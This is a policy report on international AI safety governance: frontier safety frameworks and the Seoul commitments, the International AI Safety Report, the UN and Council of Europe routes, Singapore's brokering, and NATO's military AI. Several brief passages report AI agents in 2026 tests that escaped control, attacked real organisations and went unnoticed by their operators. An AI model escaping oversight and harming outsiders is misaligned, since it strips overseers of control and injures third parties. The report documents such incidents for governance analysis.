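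Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, such as misuse by criminals, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the threshold. The companies also agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

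Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. The evaluation group METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that no Chinese signatory kept the promise. Mistral also failed to keep it, although the deadline was the summit in Paris, where the company is based.

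Companies can publish safety frameworks that commit them to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and the scores were low. The researchers, who work for SaferAI, allow that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. More seriously, they found that the wording is often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do at a threshold, or to judge afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

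Companies can also comply on paper more easily because each sets its own thresholds and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a limit it can change, though frequent revision may be sensible when models change this fast. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own rules, and notes that Anthropic and G42, one of the Emirati signatories, had promised to commission such reviews.

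In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported that the largest companies had since weakened important safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and also gave failing grades to xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institute is not neutral, but its finding that companies weakened their commitments is easier to check than its grades, because the companies had put those commitments in writing.

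### Did the summit cause the promises?

For the three leading developers, the Seoul commitments mostly recorded what they were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI adopted one later that year, as its representative said in the British press release about the commitments. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the commitments drew on all three policies.

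British pressure may have had some effect before Seoul. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Anthropic had released its policy by then, though it knew the summit was coming. OpenAI's framework appeared in mid-December 2023, more than six weeks after Bletchley. But a company would have started writing such a document well before the summit, and the idea was already circulating among American researchers.

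The evidence for the other companies is much better. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished at the same time by coincidence, and the deadline was the only thing they shared. Some might have written a framework eventually, because customers or regulators would have asked for one. But the summit got them to publish sooner and cover the same points, and Britain and South Korea can fairly take credit for that much.

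That is a real but limited influence on developers' conduct. It was strongest on companies that were behind the leaders, and it produced documents. Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise to Britain. At Bletchley, eight companies agreed to deepen access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But in April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had not given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access did come later.

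### The International AI Safety Report

The British government funds a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which it commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and is responsible for its content.

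Governments influence the international scientific report mainly through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries nominated members for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia, as well as Rwanda, Chile and New Zealand. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text and make no policy recommendations. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. The AI report can therefore be franker and produced more quickly, but the governments involved have committed themselves to much less.

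In 2026 the United States declined to endorse the second edition of the international scientific report, although its Commerce Department had appeared in the first and American officials had given feedback on drafts of the second. It did not explain whether it objected to the findings or was simply leaving another international project. The decision had little practical effect, since the writing team still included researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text. It mattered more symbolically, because the government with the most authority over frontier developers had stopped endorsing a shared account of what their models might do.

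The report probably has most effect on governments that have no experts of their own. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* says that panel members undertake to promote the findings at home. In 2026, researchers at the London think tank Chatham House also used the 2025 edition's division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks to set out possible AI crises. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of capability, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first had covered. A British-run secretariat thus keeps frontier risk in front of officials even in years when the summit host would rather discuss investment.

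There is no comparable sign that the report has changed policy. The New Delhi summit was meant to showcase the 2026 edition, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword that tied safety to fair access to computing and data. The summit still ended without concrete commitments. The report is, however, the clearest case in the summit series of something that would not have existed without a middle power, since nobody else was offering to pay for it in 2023.

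### Hiroshima, Strasbourg and the United Nations

Japan started a parallel effort in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of rich democracies. This effort, the Hiroshima Process, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, which the G7 published two days before the Bletchley summit. Much of the code resembles promises that leading American companies had made to the White House that July. Japan's more original contribution came later, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code. No organisation collects such reports for the Seoul commitments.

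Mathias Cormann, the OECD's head, described shared transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He thinks a common framework for reporting incidents could grow into an international response centre. But companies write their own reports for the G7's Hiroshima process, and nobody checks them. An article in Lawfare describes the G7 as moving from early enthusiasm for AI to concern about safety, then back to messages about prosperity.

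The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, took the most formal route, a treaty. Its 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. The treaty requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national security. The parties may choose how they deal with private companies, a concession to the United States, which had wanted companies covered only if a government opted to include them.

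When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the United States, the EU, Britain, Israel and six smaller European states signed at once. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. It takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including three members of the Council, but a year after opening it had no ratifications. All ratifications count equally, so a few very small states, such as San Marino, could bring the treaty into force. It would then bind only the states that had ratified it, and none of these very small states hosts a frontier developer. The American signature dates from the Biden administration and has little practical effect unless the Senate consents to ratification.

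The UN offers the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports. As current chair of a coalition that defends freedom online, Switzerland spoke there for about forty countries.

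According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel's preliminary report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents and described existing governance as fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. The meeting ended with a proposal to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues" without creating a regulator. Chatham House says this cannot bind the United States or China. It sees more promise in Costa Rica's suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

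| Route | Who started it | What it asks of developers | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea | Publish a framework and stop if risks stay too high | Signed the Seoul Declaration; its leading companies signed the commitments |
| Hiroshima Process | Japan, through the G7 | Follow a voluntary code and report on it | Agreed to the code in 2023 |
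| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states | Nothing directly; governments choose how to cover companies | Signed in 2024 |
| UN panel and dialogue | The General Assembly | Nothing | Voted against the panel's members |

The United States was party to the three efforts from 2023 and 2024. Only the two that included requests to companies reached developers, and both depended on the companies' consent.

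### Does cooperation have to wait for a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that better summits cannot break the deadlock. The United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry that it can regulate at home and currently prefers to shield. China will not let outsiders inspect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and without inspection nobody could verify compliance with a treaty. Middle powers worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. The paper concludes that binding cooperation may become possible only when a disaster makes inaction too damaging, and that governments should prepare for that moment.

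The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher rules for banks. The financial crisis struck all the major economies at once, so their interests matched. The G20, the central banks and the Financial Stability Forum already existed, and governments could strengthen them quickly. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

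The opposing view is that the useful work happens before a crisis, because governments in a hurry use texts that already exist. Chernobyl supports this view quite well. Within five months of the accident, governments signed two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. A milder example comes from AI, where the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use definitions of an AI system that closely follow the OECD's, which began as part of non-binding principles in 2019.

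Weaknesses in early texts also carry over into later ones. California's law turns the central promise of the Seoul summit into a duty for the largest developers, but like the Seoul text, it lets each company set its own thresholds. The law's drafters cited industry practice, so the summit can't take sole credit for it. But if the Seoul text had set common thresholds, legislators would have had a stronger model to copy, though the text would have had fewer signatories.

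Wilkinson and colleagues seem to accept that early texts have value, since they recommend drafting treaty frameworks in advance. They argue that crises speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones. Their example of a crisis without such a framework is the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Britain reorganised its own response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The covid pandemic is a harder case for both sides, because the World Health Organization had emergency rules and a committee to apply them, yet governments mostly went their own way.

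The AI incidents of summer 2026 tested the two views on a small scale. Agents escaped from tests and attacked real organisations. Outside the United States, only the European Commission could demand answers from the companies, under a law the EU had finished two years earlier. The summit declarations contained nothing that other governments could invoke. Nobody was seriously hurt, though, so the incidents do not show what a real disaster would make possible.

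A disaster might also leave smaller states worse off. Cooperation after the financial crisis depended on shared harm, and an AI failure that crippled hospitals in Chile but spared American ones would give the United States much less reason to negotiate. Even if the harm were shared, the United States and China could settle the terms between themselves. Small states have the best chance of being heard while the drafting is still dull and technical, as it is for Costa Rica's proposal on incident reports.

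## Singapore as a host and go-between

Singapore has about six million people, no frontier developer and good relations with both the United States and China. It has tried to turn those relations into influence over AI safety, mainly by bringing scientists from both countries together and by helping companies deal with both countries' rules.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, a week before a general election, Singapore gathered more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on which AI safety research the world most needed. Many of the people it wanted were probably already in Singapore for a machine-learning conference with some 8,500 participants, which the digital minister mentioned in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025).

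Eight scientists planned *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Three came from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from Mila in Quebec and one from Singapore. They based the first draft on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and Britain's institute. Participants commented in several rounds, and the writers kept the points that had broad support. Contributors took part as individuals, and the writers left out research on policy. Those two rules made it easier for people from OpenAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to put their names to the same document, but they also mean that it commits neither employer to anything.

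The priorities fall into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It includes work on secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without stealing it. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system after release and stepping in if it misbehaves.

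Tegmark and colleagues also identify work that competitors could safely share. Their first example is a risk threshold, such as the level of hacking ability at which a developer should add safeguards. Two rivals could agree on such a threshold without revealing how they train their models.

A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

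The Chinese presence also grew. Five of the 14 members of the new steering committee came from Chinese institutions. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. None of the four companies had appeared on the 2025 list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff on both lists.

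The second text is blunter than any recent summit declaration. It warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. It also treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, as a serious and irreversible source of misuse. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this was an awkward subject for some of the contributors' employers. The research priorities include testing, before release, what an open model could do if somebody deliberately retrained it for harm. But the contributors agreed only that the research is urgent, and the text does not limit what Alibaba can release.

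### Who has used it

A list of priorities matters only if somebody funds or follows it, and there is little public evidence that anyone has done so with the Consensus. Much of the attention to it comes from Singapore itself, including *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. A more independent mention came in February 2026 from Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. According to *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Tiedrich, while chairing a panel, cited the Consensus as evidence that Singapore was at the forefront of AI governance.

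Funding would be a better sign of the Consensus's influence. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo welcomed offers to fund research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but she named no funder or sum. Singapore has also set aside S$1 billion for a national AI research plan that includes work on responsible AI, but Teo did not attribute any of it to the Consensus when she mentioned the plan in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026).

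Any influence the list had on the laboratories would be hard to detect, because the list drew on their own agendas. If Anthropic funds work on a listed topic, it may be following its earlier plans.

### Why rivals might want a broker

If an American developer announced that its new model could not help anyone make a dangerous virus, Beijing could not check the claim without access to the model, which neither the company nor Washington would grant. A third party that both sides trusted could test the model in a sealed facility and report only the result. It could also explain to each country what the other's rules require of developers, or provide a place to meet.

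*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that AI makes such a broker more valuable. Even developers cannot fully explain their models' outputs, and methods of explaining a model can contradict one another. Governments therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required documents, much as drug regulators judge a medicine by its trials without knowing exactly how it works. This shifts authority towards whoever runs procedures that others trust, and a technically capable state with ties to both Washington and Beijing is well placed to run them.

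The argument holds only if the broker is good at testing, can keep secrets and is willing to publish a result that angers one of the powers. That last condition is hardest for a small state that needs both powers. The rivals also have to want an answer, but a government may prefer to keep its opponent uncertain.

The 2026 edition of the Consensus includes research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they were keeping a commitment without exposing their secrets. If that eventually worked, rivals would have much less need for a trusted broker to certify each other's claims.

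### Singapore, South Korea and India compared

Tran calls countries in this position "technological swing states" and describes three strategies they use.

South Korea delays and hedges because it is an American ally but sells more than half of its chip exports to China. It has avoided a final choice between the two powers and bargained for American waivers that let its companies keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore practises selective alignment, working with each power on particular tasks without joining either camp. Tran thinks this is easier for Singapore because its strengths lie in data services, cybersecurity and standards, which are cheaper to adapt than chip factories. India mediates over norms by changing the focus of debate. It used its role as host of the 2023 G20 summit to move the discussion of AI from precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds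 similar language in later negotiations.

These are useful descriptions, but the evidence that the strategies produce influence is weak. Tran describes the method as process-tracing, but the paper does not trace any decision that Washington or Beijing made differently because of a broker. It uses network theory as a way of thinking but measures no networks. All three countries are examples of successful manoeuvring, with no failed broker for comparison. Tran acknowledges that three cases offer only an initial exploration, not a full causal theory.

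South Korea is also a doubtful example of brokerage. It won concessions for its own companies, which is ordinary bargaining, and did not carry assurances from one rival to the other. Even that success was fragile, because the American waivers came under threat in mid-2025.

Tran expected India's 2026 AI summit to strengthen the country's role as a broker. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, but partly because it required little of any signatory. Mediation over norms can therefore succeed as diplomacy and still do little for safety.

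The paper does not discuss the Singapore Consensus, though the Consensus supports the paper's argument better than most of its examples do. People from rival countries accepted a common text through a third country's process, although they did so as individuals.

### What Singapore can offer both sides

Singapore has more technical capacity than most states its size. Its safety institute takes part in the international network's joint tests and has worked with South Korea's institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data. In 2026 it also ran a contest in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried, in English and regional languages, to make AI applications leak information.

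The government publishes AI Verify, a framework and set of tools for testing AI systems, and is starting to accredit private testers. Teo explained that businesses want testing but do not know whom to trust. This is the kind of certification Tran describes, but its customers are companies that use AI. It does not certify American frontier models to the Chinese government or Chinese ones to the US government.

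Singapore has made more progress in linking different countries' AI governance frameworks. In November 2026, its technology regulator, IMDA, and China's CAICT finished mapping their frameworks against each other, according to *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026). A mapping shows which requirements in the two frameworks match, so a company can avoid doing the same compliance work twice. Singapore had already mapped its AI Verify framework to the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A company could therefore use Singapore's frameworks as a rough bridge between the American and Chinese ones, but neither mapping obliges the US or China to accept the other's checks.

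Singapore keeps its diplomatic options open in much the same way. It has a cyber dialogue with Washington and a digital policy dialogue with Beijing. In December 2025 it sent a senior official to the summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology and economic security. The summit produced a non-binding declaration, according to Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). China has invited Singapore to join the new World AI Cooperation Organisation, and in September 2026 the ministry told parliament that it was still considering the invitation (MDDI, 2026).

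Dependence on American technology limits how neutral Singapore can be. Tran counts the data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run there as a source of Singapore's power, but they also make the country depend on American companies and on advanced chips whose export Washington controls. After the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a member of parliament asked how the government would protect Singapore's access. MDDI (2026) replied that export controls and geopolitics would keep shaping access to frontier AI and that Singapore should be "realistic". The government would use several providers and make the most of the models it could still get. This is sensible, but a government in this position would have a lot to lose by publicly certifying that an American model was unsafe.

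### ASEAN and the small states

Singapore has more room to lead among its neighbours. It chairs the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of eleven Southeast Asian states. It helped produce the group's guide to AI governance and ethics, which members later expanded to cover generative AI. Teo said in February 2026 that members were working towards shared safety benchmarks that reflect the region's concerns. A developer is more likely to use one set of tests for Southeast Asia than eleven national ones. Singapore will chair ASEAN itself in 2027.

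Singapore convenes the 108-member Forum of Small States at the United Nations and has added a digital programme through which members share experience. But ASEAN has no common position on either Pax Silica or the Chinese organisation, so Singapore cannot bargain with the major powers on the region's behalf. Singapore's regional work can influence other governments' rules and the tests available to them, though it has much less direct effect on frontier developers.

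In September 2026 Singapore went further than hosting when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Such a treaty sets out principles and institutions first and can leave detailed obligations for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt to AI development because of the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. Singapore also joined a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding government oversight of frontier models.

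Taking a position could reduce some of the trust in Singapore as a go-between, particularly in Washington, which had voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI that February. But if Singapore never asks for anything as a host, it has little influence over what its guests agree to.

### When the rivals talk directly

The United States and China held their most important AI talks of 2026 directly, without a broker. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. The United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By October the two countries were discussing AI cooperation as a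 possible result of their leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen (The Star, 2026, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*).

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require the United States and China to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. If he is right, they can set one up without a broker, even though this is where a broker might seem most useful. However, direct lines have failed before, as in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

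The American government is also missing from Singapore's own process. The 2026 Consensus has contributors from British, South Korean, Japanese, Indian and EU public bodies and from CAICT, but neither its contributor list nor the 2025 one includes anyone from a US federal agency. Singapore has instead connected Chinese institutions with American companies and universities. Those contacts did not prevent political conflict. Less than four months after the second meeting, three American agencies accused Alibaba and five other Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

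### What hosting changed

Much of the Consensus's content would probably exist without Singapore. Its first draft came from published agendas, and Chinese and American experts were already contributing to the International AI Safety Report. Staff from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, helped run the 2026 meeting and could have organised something similar elsewhere.

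The evidence that Singapore affected attendance is more convincing. China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, and a meeting run by Beijing would put off many Americans. Few governments could have brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and a Chinese state institute into the same drafting process. Singapore may also have influenced the agenda. It published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the same subject came up at the meeting in May. But almost everyone in the field was worried about agents by then, so the subject might have come up anyway.

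There is no sign yet that these meetings have changed what the American and Chinese governments agree on, but they might still help with the details. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacks private-sector involvement. That is a serious gap, because a company will often be the first to know that its agent has escaped. Singapore already brings together companies from both sides, and one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, has said that countries can find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Company engineers meeting there could work out what counts as an incident and what a useful warning would contain, but Washington and Beijing would still have to adopt the result.

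## NATO and military AI

Singapore has to persuade Washington to listen, but NATO already gives most of Europe's small states a formal way to raise issues with the United States. The alliance has 32 members, ranging from the United States to Iceland, which has no army. They have had agreed principles for their own military use of AI since 2021, and since 2025 NATO has bought or adopted several American AI systems. The allies have asked very little of the companies that build frontier models.

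### Blocking, drafting and hosting

NATO takes no votes. Officials circulate a text, and it passes if no ally objects by a deadline. Luxembourg therefore has the same formal power to block as Germany. Hungary and Turkey used a similar power to delay Sweden's membership until 2024, since every member has to ratify the entry of a new one. But the United States can also block, so small allies cannot pass a text that it opposes.

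Small allies have more influence in technical work. Experts from member countries draft NATO's standardisation agreements, which cover matters such as ammunition sizes and data formats. Each government then decides whether to ratify an agreement and can attach reservations. A small country with a good specialist can shape a draft because the larger allies often have no strong view on the details.

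Every ally has to approve NATO's common budgets, which pay for the alliance's own headquarters, networks and software. Each ally's share follows a formula based largely on national income. In 2025 the United States and Germany each paid about 16 percent and Luxembourg paid less than 0.2 percent. The budgets totalled about €4.6 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent of what the allies spent on defence.

Small allies have probably gained the most influence by hosting alliance centres. Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre soon after it joined NATO in 2004, and the centre opened in Tallinn in 2008, a year after cyberattacks hit Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. The centre brought together the lawyers who wrote the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), which government lawyers still consult on how international law applies to cyberattacks.

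The centre now works with frontier AI. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) describes the centre's Crossed Swords exercise of 2 to 6 November 2026. Participants used OpenAI's tools to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Estonia thus helps teach allied operators how to supervise agents, but there is no evidence that the work in Tallinn changed how OpenAI builds agents.

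### Six principles and a review board

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use. *Lawfulness* means that military AI must comply with national and international law. Under *responsibility and accountability*, a human must answer for what the system does. *Explainability and traceability* require that people can understand and review the system. *Reliability* means testing a system for defined uses throughout its life. *Governability* means that operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. *Bias mitigation* means taking steps to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data.

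These are political commitments by the allies and NATO's own bodies. NATO describes them as a baseline that does not override members' existing obligations. They apply to a company only if a government writes them into a contract.

Much of the wording of NATO's principles comes from the United States. The Pentagon had adopted five AI principles in February 2020, and its version of governability already required people to be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system. The main addition in NATO's list is lawfulness. Most of the content would therefore have existed without the smaller allies. They gained a shared commitment to it, which depended on the United States honouring it.

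In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board to help apply the principles. According to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*, each member state names one person to the board, so Albania has as many seats as the United States. NATO describes it as a forum for allies and the focal point of its work on responsible AI. The board can advise, but nothing public suggests that it can stop a purchase or inspect a developer.

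The board's main task was to develop a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check whether new AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline. When NATO published a revised AI strategy in July 2024, the allies were still planning to identify existing testing and certification services and to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices". NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard since.

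NATO's revised AI strategy gives smaller allies an opening by proposing an alliance-wide system for testing AI, built on the test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Those centres are spread across the alliance, and a small country can run one well without building any AI models.

### American systems and their terms

NATO's biggest AI purchase is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025. The system uses large language models and other kinds of AI to combine intelligence and help commanders choose targets and plan operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the purchase took only six months from stating the requirement, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The price is not public, according to Breaking Defense's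 *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

| System | Supplier | Use | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System NATO, bought in March 2025 | Palantir | Intelligence, targeting and planning at NATO's military headquarters | Commanders can use AI "safely and securely", with no further detail |
| Google Distributed Cloud, announced in November 2025 | Google | Classified work at a NATO–Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland | Data stays on NATO territory and under NATO's control |
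| Daybreak cyber models, announced in November 2026 | OpenAI | Finding and fixing weaknesses in NATO's networks | Vetted users and authorised security work only |

The Google system also includes the company's Gemini models, according to Breaking Defense. It runs on machines cut off from the internet. This helps protect NATO's data, as Google Cloud (2025) says, but it presumably also prevents Google from monitoring how people use the models, so NATO would have to watch for misuse or misbehaviour itself.

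OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. That would be enough for 3,000 hacking attempts at the largest token budget that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI sets the conditions and decides who counts as a trusted defender. There is no public sign that NATO set conditions in return, such as access to the company's safety tests or notice of incidents. The contracts are confidential and may be stricter than the announcements.

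Some users of these systems are cautious. A British vice-admiral, quoted by Janes, said that NATO was only "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do and that it should use AI in decisions under clear constraints. Allies could in principle turn that caution into common rules, but they disagree even on simpler terms. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) reports that members cannot agree on what makes a cloud service "sovereign", which delays purchases.

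### Nothing on loss of control

The revised strategy mentions frontier models once, as an example of AI that can do many kinds of tasks. The allies agreed that the safety concerns raised by new AI technologies were "significant", particularly for military use, and that NATO should use its convening power to influence international norms. The strategy does not address loss of control, testing models for dangerous abilities, or developers' obligations to the public.

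Governability comes closest. It would cover a planning tool that a headquarters can turn off if it starts giving strange advice. It fits less well with agents like those that attacked real organisations during tests in 2026, because their operators did not notice at first and so would not have known to turn them off.

Later NATO texts do not seem to have filled the gap. The June 2025 Hague summit declaration mentions emerging technology but not AI. Before the July 2026 Ankara summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention the most pressing AI question for many allies, whether Washington would let them use the most capable cyber models. No publicly known NATO document from 2025 or 2026 sets conditions for frontier models or deals with loss of control. NATO treats AI mainly as a technology to adopt quickly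 and one that enemies may use. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said before Ankara that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that NATO had to adapt.

American policy helps explain the silence. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, argues that agreement on responsible military AI depended on American leadership. Europeans assumed that the United States, and the weapons they bought from it, would stay within the common principles. In Donald Trump's second term, a presidential memorandum and the Pentagon's new AI strategy both aimed to speed up the armed forces' adoption of frontier AI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already urged them to "aggressively adopt" AI, as German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* records. A stricter NATO text would need the consent of the United States, the ally least likely to agree because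 its government sees restraint as a handicap.

States that want to discuss these dangers do so elsewhere. In September 2026, 22 countries called for AI to stay under human control and for governments to share information about serious incidents, according to Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026). Neither the United States nor China took part.

### The gap in European law

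Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments did not want the EU judging their weapons.

Despite the exemption, a general-purpose model sold for both civilian and military use remains under the Act for its civilian use. OpenAI and Google therefore still owe the European Commission risk assessments and incident reports for models on the ordinary market, even if an army also uses them. The Act does not cover the military use itself, so no EU official checks whether a language model gives reliable advice on targets. A company that trained a model only for armed forces would probably have no duties under the Act.

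That last case may matter more as governments order their own versions of frontier models. The European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025) recommends that the EU bring military and security uses into a revised Act. That seems unlikely, since the same governments that asked for the exemption would have to give it up. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* suggests the less ambitious step of a common set of basic rules that both the EU and NATO could apply while keeping their separate roles. The difference between the two bodies matters considerably to small states, because they helped pass the EU's binding rules for model developers by majority vote, while a single objection could have blocked those rules in NATO.

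### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). No ally can veto the final text, because a state that dislikes it can decline to sign without stopping the others. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS in Singapore, traces how support changed.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
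|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 three weeks later, then 45 | No | No |

Spain hosted the third summit, which 85 states attended. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

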